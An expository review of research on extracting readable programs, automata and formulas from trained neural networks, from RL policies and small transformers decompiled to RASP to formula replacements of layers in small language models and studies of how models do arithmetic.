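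Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, recorded the decisions of a network trained as Aurora was and evolved symbolic rules to match them. The rules could use arithmetic, logical tests and an operator that measures whether a quantity has been rising or falling. They could also set a flag to record that the connection was recovering from congestion. The result is a small, readable tree. It raises the sending rate while delays are stable, raises it more slowly once delays start to grow, and cuts it when congestion sets in. It then sets the flag and waits for delays to settle before returning to normal.

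One set of rules did not suit all network conditions, so the researchers grouped the conditions into four ranges, trained a separate teacher for each and extracted rules from all four. A simple classifier picks which rules to use. They tested everything on an emulated link of 30 megabits per second that dropped packets at random, and on a link whose capacity alternated between 20 and 40 megabits per second. The paper gives the drop rate as 1% in one place and 2% in another. CUBIC and BBR are hand-designed methods. The error is the mean squared distance from ideal throughput.

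| Method | Time per decision (µs) | Throughput, lossy link | Error, lossy link | Error, alternating link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | under 10 | 1.27 | 823.02 | 126.07 |
| BBR | under 10 | 25.76 | 92.96 | 123.82 |
| Aurora | 864 | 27.55 | 26.29 | 53.22 |
| One set of rules | 23 | 28.40 | 7.29 | 85.03 |
| Four sets of rules | 37 | 28.55 | 4.14 | 43.83 |

The four-part version is 23 times faster than Aurora and more accurate on both links. Little of that speed comes from doing less arithmetic. Removing 95% of Aurora's weights only reduced its decision time to 703 microseconds, so most of the delay probably comes from running a network at all. The single set of rules, which is the plain case of extraction, did worse than Aurora on the alternating link. The four-part version learned from four specialist teachers.

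Sharan and colleagues also tested whether the symbolic form itself helps. They compressed Aurora into a network half its size, which cut the average return from 832 to 641, and then extracted rules from the smaller network. The rules scored 687, better than the smaller network but well below Aurora, so the test supports only a modest benefit from the symbolic form.

### Do programs generalise better?

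The racing results suggested that a short program handles new situations better than the network it came from. The usual explanation is that a program with few inputs and constants can't fit the peculiarities of one track. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the usual experiments, which they argue handicapped the networks by giving them more inputs than the programs used or a reward that encouraged recklessness. They still believe programs have an advantage, but one that would show only on harder problems.

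For the racing car, they suspected that the programs survived new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward at each step is

```
β·(speed along the track) − (speed across it) − (speed × distance from the centre line)
```

The original networks used β = 1. With β = 0.5, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track (CG-Speedway-1, called G-Track-1 in the paper). Of those, 76% also finished one of its two unseen tracks and 69% finished the other. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish a lap, but all 4 also finished both unseen tracks.

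So a network can generalise here, but the percentages exclude the many runs that never learned the training track. Slow driving doesn't fully explain the programs' success, because the NDPS program averaged 1:01 per lap on the easier track, faster than the cautious networks' 1:17, and still finished both unseen tracks.

The second comparison uses Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves around and picks up or puts down markers. Its programs came from LEAPS, a system that searches for high-scoring programs without a network to imitate. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same limited view as the programs, only the cells next to the agent, plus its own last action. All policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells. These are the returns on 100 × 100 grids, where 1 is the maximum:

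| Task | Programs (LEAPS) | Network that receives the whole grid | Network with the limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The limited view helps because it leaves the policy with strategies that work at any size, such as following the right-hand wall out of a maze. This is the paper's strongest result, and it shows that the apparent benefit of programs came largely from their inputs.

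On the third task, getting a car out of a tight parking space, neither programs nor networks were clearly better. Programs succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of the tighter test cases, while networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, but no network did.

Rajabpour and colleagues then propose a problem that should favour programs, a maze with few walls to follow, where the agent has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a program that performs breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and it solved mazes of both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells. The networks averaged about 0.1. This comparison also has a weakness, because the program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, while the paper says the agent senses only nearby cells.

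PROPEL's results on unseen tracks also look less one-sided when networks that failed on their own training track are excluded. Verma and colleagues tested every policy on the four tracks it had not trained on, which gives 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs usually finished in 10 and the networks in 2. But the networks trained on two of the five tracks usually crashed even on those tracks. Without them, 12 combinations remain. The programs usually finished in 5 of these and the networks in 2, and the networks were faster in both.

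The 2018 programs generalised better than the particular networks they were extracted from. To attribute this to extraction, an experimenter would also have to train a network on the programs' few inputs with a cautious reward, and check whether the programs still generalise better.

### Language models that write the program

The searches above build programs by trying small variations. A language model can write a whole program at once and revise it after seeing where it fails. Some projects do this without any trained policy, such as *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In *Program Distillation* (2026), the language model itself is the teacher. Reproducing a policy that someone else has trained is a different task, and most tests so far have used easier targets.

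*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models could rewrite hidden policies as code after watching them play. It used 75 policies for five games, including poker and a snake game. The models could also write opponents to provoke revealing moves. The score compares how far the reconstruction's actions are from the hidden policy's with how far a simple starting program's are. If the starting program's average distance is 0.50 and the reconstruction's is 0.14, the model has closed 72% of the gap.

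That was the average for the best model, GPT-5, and the weakest closed 34%. The score uses the best of five rounds, which raises it slightly. No model reproduced more than 7 of the 75 policies almost perfectly. Designing opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, mostly by small amounts. GPT-5 did worse when it was asked for several candidate programs, which were then weighed against the evidence, with an average distance of 0.23 against 0.15. That approach is like the one in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025). All the hidden policies were programs written by language models, so a short exact answer always existed, which may not be true for a trained network.

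*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) uses transformers to turn a neural network's recorded inputs and actions into a compact program. The networks control simulated creatures that evolve in an artificial world, and each program is judged by its fidelity to the network. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extract a decision tree from an agent's policy with DAgger and use a language model only to put the tree's path for a given decision into words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately.

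Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) achieved the highest fidelity in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, but the result depends on an unusual network. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a Breakout-playing network into Python. The models had the weights and the game's rules but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The code also shows that the network tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and ignores the bricks.

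However, Astra had written that network's weights itself, without any training. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of those are so large that the units they feed act as on/off switches, so the network was already a program written as weights. A network trained by reinforcement learning for the same kind of game uses nearly all its weights, most of them small. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, including what each action did.

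## Programs from small transformers and recurrent networks

The Breakout network was written as a program, but it is harder to tell whether ordinary training ever leaves a short program in a network's weights. Researchers have mostly studied this question in small networks, on tasks with a known short solution, such as sorting a list, copying a string or checking that brackets match. A reader can then judge whether an extracted program makes sense.

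### Automata from recurrent networks

This work began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the network's state, after each symbol. A recurrent network resembles a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. An automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every 1. To extract an automaton, a researcher has to group the network's many possible lists of numbers so that each group acts as one state.

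In 1996, Omlin and Giles formed the groups by cutting the range of each number into equal intervals. Even with only two intervals, a state of 8 numbers gives 256 groups, and a state of 100 numbers gives about 10^30. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided the fixed grid. They used L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that builds the smallest automaton consistent with a teacher's answers:

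1. L\* asks the network whether it accepts particular strings, and proposes an automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method builds a second, cruder automaton from the network's own states, which at first all belong to one group.
3. It runs the two automata side by side until they disagree about a string, and gives that string to the network.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, L\* receives the string as a counterexample and makes a new proposal. If the network contradicts the crude automaton, the method splits one group of states in two.
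5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the automata agree or time runs out.

Every state in the final automaton therefore corresponds to a real difference in how the network treats some input. The agreement in step 5 doesn't prove that either automaton matches the network, though. Some networks also lead to automata with more than 30,000 states. The most useful result was that the method, as a by-product, found strings misclassified by some networks that had scored 100% on both training and test strings from simple languages.

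### Python from recurrent networks

An automaton with thousands of states is no easier to read than a network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, looked for formulas that describe the transitions instead. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

1. Train recurrent networks of increasing size and keep the smallest one that does the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights with transformations that don't change its outputs, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
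3. Record the states the network reaches. If they fall into clusters, label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that link these labels to the inputs and outputs, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

A network that adds binary numbers shows how step 3 works. Its states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the digit to write and the digit to carry. For whole numbers, the method checks whether the gaps between states are all multiples of one number. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 0.2.

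Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding any that the networks could not learn perfectly. It produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and both failed on 19. Newer language models would surely do better, but MIPS does not use human code and gets its programs from what the network learned. It depends on the network's states forming neat clusters, which they are more likely to do in the smallest network that can do a task than in a large one.

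### Attention and RASP

A transformer uses attention heads to gather information from many positions at once, instead of carrying a state from one symbol to the next. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, using a query computed at the current position and a key computed at the position being scored. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions. A small neural network then processes the result at each position separately.

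*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language with the same operations as a transformer. Its `select` operation determines which positions are relevant to each position, `aggregate` averages the information from the selected positions, and element-wise operations act on each position alone. A RASP program shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) linked short RASP programs to length generalisation, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training. This work does not show that trained transformers contain RASP programs.

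Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to find out by working backwards from the weights. The networks were ordinary transformers, unlike the restricted ones that some groups design for easy conversion into programs. Their dialect, D-RASP, uses softmax weights as transformers do, and adds a `project` operation that turns information into a score for each possible output. In simplified notation, this is the program they extracted from a network that finds the most frequent character in a string:

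```
1. shares = aggregate(token, equal weight on every position)
2. scores = project(shares, each character to itself)
3. output = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "banana", the network receives a start marker, the six letters and a separator, and must give its answer after the separator. Line 1 averages over these eight positions, so `shares` holds the fraction of positions that each symbol occupies. Line 2 multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and sets the markers' scores to zero.

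| | a | n | b | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Score | 3,750 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax gives almost all the probability to the highest score, so the output is "a". The program agreed with the network on 99% of inputs, and its accuracy rounded to 100%, so the network is wrong in most of the cases where the two differ.

### Step one: an exact rewriting

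At the first layer, the information at each position is a sum of two lists of numbers, one that depends on the character and one that depends on the position. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it can be multiplied out:

```
score = (query character + query position) × (key character + key position)
      = character × character  +  character × position
      + position × character   +  position × position
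```

Each of the four products becomes one `select` line with its own table of numbers. The first table has a row and a column for every character, regardless of how many numbers the network uses internally, so a reader can look up how strongly an "a" at one position draws on a "b" at another. The same expansion works in later layers, with one variable for each route information can take to reach them.

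Layer normalisation prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms. Before each step, a transformer divides the numbers at each position by their spread, which depends on all the numbers together and differs from input to input. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed constant can replace the spread with almost no effect on the outputs. They prove that if the replacement is exact, any transformer built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a D-RASP program that computes the same function. In practice, they train the constants to keep the outputs as close as possible to those of the original model.

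The resulting program can have millions of lines. A network with four layers of four heads starts with two variables, character and position. In the first layer, each head adds a new version of each variable, bringing the total to ten, and the small neural network, once split to handle each variable separately, doubles that to 20. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the last layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which adds up to 16 million lines. The full program for one network trained on the most-frequent-character task had 16,201,616 lines.

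### Step two: removing what doesn't matter

The second step deletes everything that has no causal effect on the output. To test a connection, Huang and colleagues replace the information passing through it with a constant and check how the predictions change. They test all connections at once by giving each an adjustable gate. Training then favours closing as many gates as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original. They avoid writing out the 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and layers, then the remaining routes, then the individual score terms.

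The method then tries to replace each remaining table of numbers with a named operation, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before the query". It keeps a replacement only if agreement with the network stays at or above 95% of its level after pruning. It tests the small neural networks in a similar way. If no named operation fits, a person has to study a heat map of the table or a sample of the function's inputs and outputs.

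Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties on size, which produces a Pareto front of programs. They count the extraction as a success if any program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, and they report the shortest program that does. For the four-layer network above, that program had three lines. Pruning a one-layer network's initial 56-line program gave the same three lines.

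The program for copying a string in which no symbol repeats has two rounds of attention:

```
1. sel1     = select(query = position, key = position, rule: key is one before query)
2. previous = aggregate(token, using sel1)
3. sel2     = select(query = token, key = previous, rule: key equals query)
4. next     = aggregate(token, using sel2)
5. scores   = project(next, each symbol to itself)
6. bonus    = a constant that favours the end marker
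7. output   = softmax(scores + bonus)
```

Suppose the string is 1 3 4 2, and the network has written 1 3 after the separator. Lines 1 and 2 label every position with the symbol just before it, so the 4 in the original string gets the label 3. The current symbol is 3, so line 3 selects the position with that label and line 4 copies the 4 from it. At the separator, a special rule selects the position after the start marker, which holds the first symbol. After the final 2, the matching position is the separator. Line 5 ignores markers, so the constant in line 6 makes the network write the end marker. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models by other means.

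### Which networks gave up a program

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the network that performed best on long inputs, plus some others for comparison. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the formal languages, the network has to output, at every position, which symbols could come next.

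| | Tasks with a network that worked on longer inputs | Decompiled | Other tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity, the even-or-odd problem that a two-state automaton solves. Extraction could also work for some networks and fail for others trained on the same task. Three networks copied strings backwards perfectly at training lengths. Two of them still got more than 99% of the longest inputs right, and both could be turned into programs. The third got none of the longest inputs right, and its extraction failed.

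Some of the extracted programs are more informative than others. The program for the language of any number of 1s is a single line that ignores the input, and two other languages needed only a table of which symbol can follow which. The program for brackets nested at most four deep is more informative. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, and a small function then compares them. Because there is always exactly one start marker, the function can use its share as the scale for judging whether the nesting has reached four. The extraction also succeeded for brackets nested at most two or twelve deep but failed for three, although the depth-three network was perfect at every length. No property of the task explains this difference, so it probably comes from how that network used layer normalisation.

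### What the 90% rule lets through

The 90% threshold is stricter for tasks with long outputs, because the program has to match the network at every position that counts. If a network writes 50 symbols and mistakes are independent, 90% agreement on whole strings requires about 99.8% agreement on each symbol. A task with a single answer requires only 90% agreement on that answer, and random guessing would reach 50% when the only answers are 0 and 1. The test inputs are also random, so rare cases hardly affect the score. The tree that played toy Pong had a perfect score until a solver found a losing start, and Huang and colleagues did not search for such counterexamples.

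Picking the shortest acceptable program favours the conclusion that networks contain simple programs. A longer program on the same Pareto front may match the network better, and its extra lines could describe something the network does. Huang and colleagues partly address this concern with a stability check on 21 networks. For 17 of them, the other acceptable programs used only a subset or a superset of the connections in the reported one, and for 10 the programs were identical.

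Two of the published programs also fall below the threshold in their final, readable form. When named operations replaced the learned ones, agreement dropped from 92% to 80% for a program that solves three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. Each task has a second program, from a different network, that stays above 90%. Across all the published programs, named operations replaced only 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the small neural networks. The rest of each program is a short outline with tables that someone still has to interpret. In the sorting program, for example, the crucial line is a large table that favours numbers slightly greater than the current one.

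Agreement on outputs also can't settle which program a network runs. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two RASP programs that detect the letter a followed by b. One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines "the previous letter is a" with "the current letter is b". After Tracr compiled both into weights, their outputs agreed at all 98 positions across every string of up to four letters. Huang and colleagues have better evidence than outputs alone, because they derive the lines of their programs from the network's own weights. Their method can also distinguish mechanisms. On a harder copying task, it showed that a network at training step 3,300 matched the last two symbols with two separate rules and added their scores, while the finished network combined three symbols in one large table. But the method also refits the small neural networks and learns new constants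 during pruning, and it checks the result only by its outputs.

A stronger test would use networks whose true program is known in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) argues that such networks provide the clearest ground truth for methods that locate computations. Earlier projects recovered RASP programs from networks built by the compiler Tracr, but compiled weights may be much tidier than trained ones.

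### Why the readable networks are the ones that generalise

A network that actually runs a short program made of lines such as "give every position equal weight" should work on long inputs, because such lines do not mention length. The converse, that a network which generalises to long inputs will contain a short program, is an empirical claim. It held for all eight algorithmic tasks and failed for five of the 14 languages.

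One of those five failures may support the claim. Transformers have difficulty generalising perfectly on the language involved, and theoretical results show that C-RASP, a related dialect linked to length generalisation, can't express it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network scored 100% only because their random test strings were too easy. If so, the failed extraction reflected what the network had learned more accurately than the test score did.

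The success rule also contributes to the pattern. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including those where the network gives wrong answers. Erratic mistakes are hard to reproduce in a few lines, so a network that runs a simple program on short inputs but breaks down on long ones would fail the test. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols and poor beyond that. When they required agreement only up to 50 symbols, three of the six became decompilable. For the other three, agreement stayed near zero once a constant replaced the standard deviation in layer normalisation, so those networks were hard to simplify even on the lengths they handled well.

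When the researchers trained ten more networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the link was strong but not exact:

| Task | Worked on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 of 10 | 7 |
| Copying backwards | 8 of 10 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 of 10 | 7 |
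| Counting | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 of 10 | 2 |

The ten networks trained to find the most frequent character reduced to seven different wiring diagrams but only one program. This favours programs over wiring diagrams, because different attention heads can do the same calculation.

Huang and colleagues say that nobody should expect to decompile a network that fails to generalise, and they treat each failed extraction as a finding about the network. This is reasonable if the method reliably finds short programs when they exist. Its failure on depth-three brackets suggests that it sometimes misses them, in which case a failed extraction is weak evidence that a network is tangled.

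### What larger models would require

Every network in these experiments learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, since its training covers everything from grammar to facts about the world. They think it could plausibly contain separate short programs for particular subtasks, and the induction heads in real models are consistent with that idea. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason for more doubt. It predicts that large transformers begin by mixing many computations chaotically, so training may never find a short program for a task even if one exists. Neither view has been tested directly.

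The method would also have to change because it assumes that the network adds position information to each symbol at the input. Many current models use rotary encoding, which applies position inside the attention score, so the four-way expansion above would need a new form. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists rotary encoding among several features of current models that break the assumptions of RASP and Tracr. Vocabulary size is another obstacle. A table that relates every symbol to every other is manageable with 150 symbols, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000, so each table would have about 2.5 billion entries. The table in the harder copying task relates every combination of three symbols to every other combination, so it would need more than 10^28 entries with that vocabulary.

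To show that the readable parts of a large model are the ones that generalise, researchers would have to isolate one subtask and extract its program from ordinary inputs. They could then use the program to predict which longer or more unusual inputs the model will get wrong, and run the model on those inputs to check. The experiments on small transformers did not test the extracted programs this way, because they measured generalisation and readability on the same range of input lengths.

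## Formulas in place of parts of a language model

Extraction has worked best where a network had a component designed to represent the answer, as a graph network does for forces, or where the task was known to have a short solution. Language models meet neither condition. Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to fit formulas to one language model's answers to arithmetic questions and to replace some of another's internal layers with formulas. All the models in this section are small or date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are evidence about how extraction works, not about what the strongest current models can do.

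### Arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B

Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights, to add two three-digit numbers, multiply them, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of 1s and 0s. They told the model to reply with only the number, but it often wrote out steps first, so a script extracted the final number from the reply. SymTorch treated the whole process as one function from input numbers to an answer, and PySR searched for a formula that matched it.

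```
Addition
  correct:   x0 + x1
  selected:  x0 + x1·(1.07 + 1/(x0 − 70.16) − 0.00013·(x1 + 1/(sin(x1) + 0.80)))

Multiplication
  correct:   x0·x1
  selected:  x1·(x0 + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0)))

Celsius to Fahrenheit
  correct:   1.8·x0 + 32
  selected:  1/((x0 − 168.86)·(x0 − 129.65)) + x0/(x0 − 51.87) + 33.79
```

The correct formula was on the Pareto front for these three tasks, but the selection rule never chose it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model gets the tasks mostly right, with some systematic errors. The Celsius formula is probably misprinted, since it gives about 32 for 30 °C instead of 86. The addition formula in the same table is missing a plus sign, which is restored above.

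SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, a page of the package's documentation, contains the full list of candidates for addition, fitted to just 50 pairs of numbers. These are five of them:

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1002.9 | 1 | 152,241 | none |
| x0 + x1 | 3 | 8,858 | 1.42 |
| x0 + x1·(0.98 + 1/(x0 − 70.19)) | 10 | 1,634 | 0.61 |
| The selected formula | 22 | 1,009 | 0.11 |
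| The longest formula | 30 | 705 | 0.006 |

The plain sum has by far the highest score, but PySR did not select it because its error is above the default cut-off of 1.5 times the lowest error, here 1,057.

Most of the error that ruled out the plain sum seems to come from a single answer. An intermediate list from the same search includes the plain sum with one extra term, 1/(0.854 − 0.0124·x0), which is about −600 when x0 is 69 and shrinks quickly on either side. Adding this term cuts the error by 7,201, and one answer that is 600 too low among 50 would contribute 600²/50 = 7,200. The other long formulas contain similar spikes near 69. The "systematic error" is therefore mostly one bad reply, and the selected formula, which is built around it, makes absurd predictions nearby, such as about −2,460 for 70 + 500.

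Multiplication shows the same pattern. Adding either of two very different terms to the plain product removes more than 99% of its error. One term is large only when x1 is near 983, and the other only when the sine of x0 is near 0.054. Both probably fit the same wrong answer. The sine of a whole number, in radians, varies almost randomly from one number to the next, so a term that depends on it can single out one data point.

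Squared error encourages this, because one answer that is 600 off counts as much as 36 answers that are 100 off. Formulas are also better suited to smooth deviations, while the model often gets just one digit wrong, such as answering 1,445 for 972 + 373. The experiment therefore shows only that the model's answers follow the plain sum closely, with occasional errors that no short formula describes.

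For counting, by contrast, the correct formula did not appear among the candidates at all. In the documentation's run on 25 random strings of four digits, the model's average answer was 2.92, although such strings contain two 1s on average. The failure came from the model as well as the search, since the model's answers barely resembled counts.

### Replacing layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B

The other experiment goes inside a model. Each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, has an attention part and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network takes 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. Symbolic regression can't search over 1,536 inputs, since its cost grows exponentially with their number, so Tan and colleagues compressed the numbers first:

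1. Run the model on about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and record what enters and leaves the feed-forward network.
2. Find the directions along which the recorded numbers vary most, called principal components. Keep 32 for the input and 8 for the output.
3. Use PySR on 6,000 samples to find eight formulas, one for each output component, with the 32 input components as variables.
4. Replace the feed-forward network with the formulas, and expand their eight results back to 1,536 numbers.

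They measured the damage in perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · sum of log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )
```

If the model gave every correct next token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity would be 10. Lower is better, and the unmodified model scores about 10.8.

Tan and colleagues tested replacing each of the 28 layers alone, then replaced them in order, starting with those whose replacement did the least harm. The first four were layers 15, 17, 10 and 13, all near the middle. Replacing the first three raised perplexity by 1.65, compared with 3.14 for three evenly spaced layers in an earlier trial.

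The table compares the formulas with two controls. "Compression only" compresses the numbers to 32 and 8 components but keeps the original feed-forward network, and "skipped" leaves that network out.

| Layers | Perplexity added by formulas | Compression only | Skipped | Speed gained with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
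| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 | 4.8% | 315 MB (5.4%) |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 10 | 19.7 | 58.7 | 40.8 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

Compression causes most of the damage, and the formulas add almost nothing to it. They closely match the compressed version, but that version is a poor copy of the original. The damage from leaving out one feed-forward network is 0.565, so the formulas recover only about a fifth of what the network contributed.

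Replacing any one of the ten layers alone raises perplexity by 0.44 to 0.59, which adds up to less than 5 across the layers, but replacing all ten together raises it by 19.7. Near the beginning of the network, the formulas can do much more damage by themselves. In layer 1, compression adds 4.8 to perplexity and the formulas add 1,982.

Tan and colleagues say the method may not compete with established ways of speeding up models, and that they tested it only on the kind of text used to fit the formulas. They also say the modified model lies on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar open models, but their measurements support this only for up to four replaced layers. With five, the modified Qwen has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B (14.21) but is slower, processing 5,302 tokens a second against Llama's 6,048.

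### Why these formulas explain little

The variables in the formulas are a bigger obstacle to understanding the layer than the formulas' accuracy. In the particle experiments, the variables were masses and distances, so a physicist could recognise an inverse-square law. A principal component is a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers, chosen because it varies a lot. It may mix grammar, topic and position in the sentence, and SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* warns that high-dimensional representations often entangle several features. A formula such as "output 3 = 0.4 × component 7 × component 12" would be short and exact, but the reader would still have to find out what components 7 and 12 stand for.

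### Partial rules in arithmetic

Better variables would help only if the model computes its answer by a method that can be written down briefly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a prompt, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. This located a small set of components that reproduced 96% of the model's arithmetic performance with everything else held at its average activity. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers produce the answer there.

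In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. Each tends to respond to a simple pattern. One neuron is active when a subtraction's result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers between 140 and 160, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise, even though none of them can subtract.

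Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts with the highest activations for that neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy on the covered prompts did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from an algorithm or a memorised table.

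The researchers chose the kinds of rule themselves and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. The account also does little to explain the model's errors. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching rule neurons than prompts it got right, and on the wrong ones the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker.

### One method on a helix

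Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, dispute the conclusion that no single algorithm is at work. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the newer Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. Inside all three, a number a is represented approximately by a weighted combination of nine quantities:

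```
a,  and  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

As *a* increases, the first quantity traces a straight line, and each cosine-sine pair traces a circle, completing one turn every T steps. Together they form a kind of helix. Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles, as on a clock face. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the line supply the rest of the answer.

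Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix by intervening on GPT-J. They ran it on a prompt with a different first number, inserted the internal numbers for the original first number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The real internal numbers raised it by 8.34, a reconstruction from the nine quantities by 7.21, and a reconstruction from nine principal components by 6.13. For addition, the nine quantities, which have a known meaning, therefore captured more of what the model uses than nine principal components did. The principal components did better on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the helix is not a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

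The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Plotted against the inputs, a neuron that reads the circle with T = 10 would look like a rule about last digits, and one that reads the line would look like a rule about ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark model individual neurons in this way, so many partial rules could be pieces of one rotation. However, their detailed tracing covers only addition in GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each were specific to it. Both found their mechanisms using prompts that the models answer correctly, so neither gives a program that would reproduce the mistakes GPT-J makes on a fifth of the sums, as a high-fidelity surrogate would have to.

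### A bag of rules for Othello

A similar debate concerns OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. *From States to Dynamics*, a study of the network's rule violations, reports that it has 25.3 million weights and was trained on 20 million random games. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the network, reports that its preferred move is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

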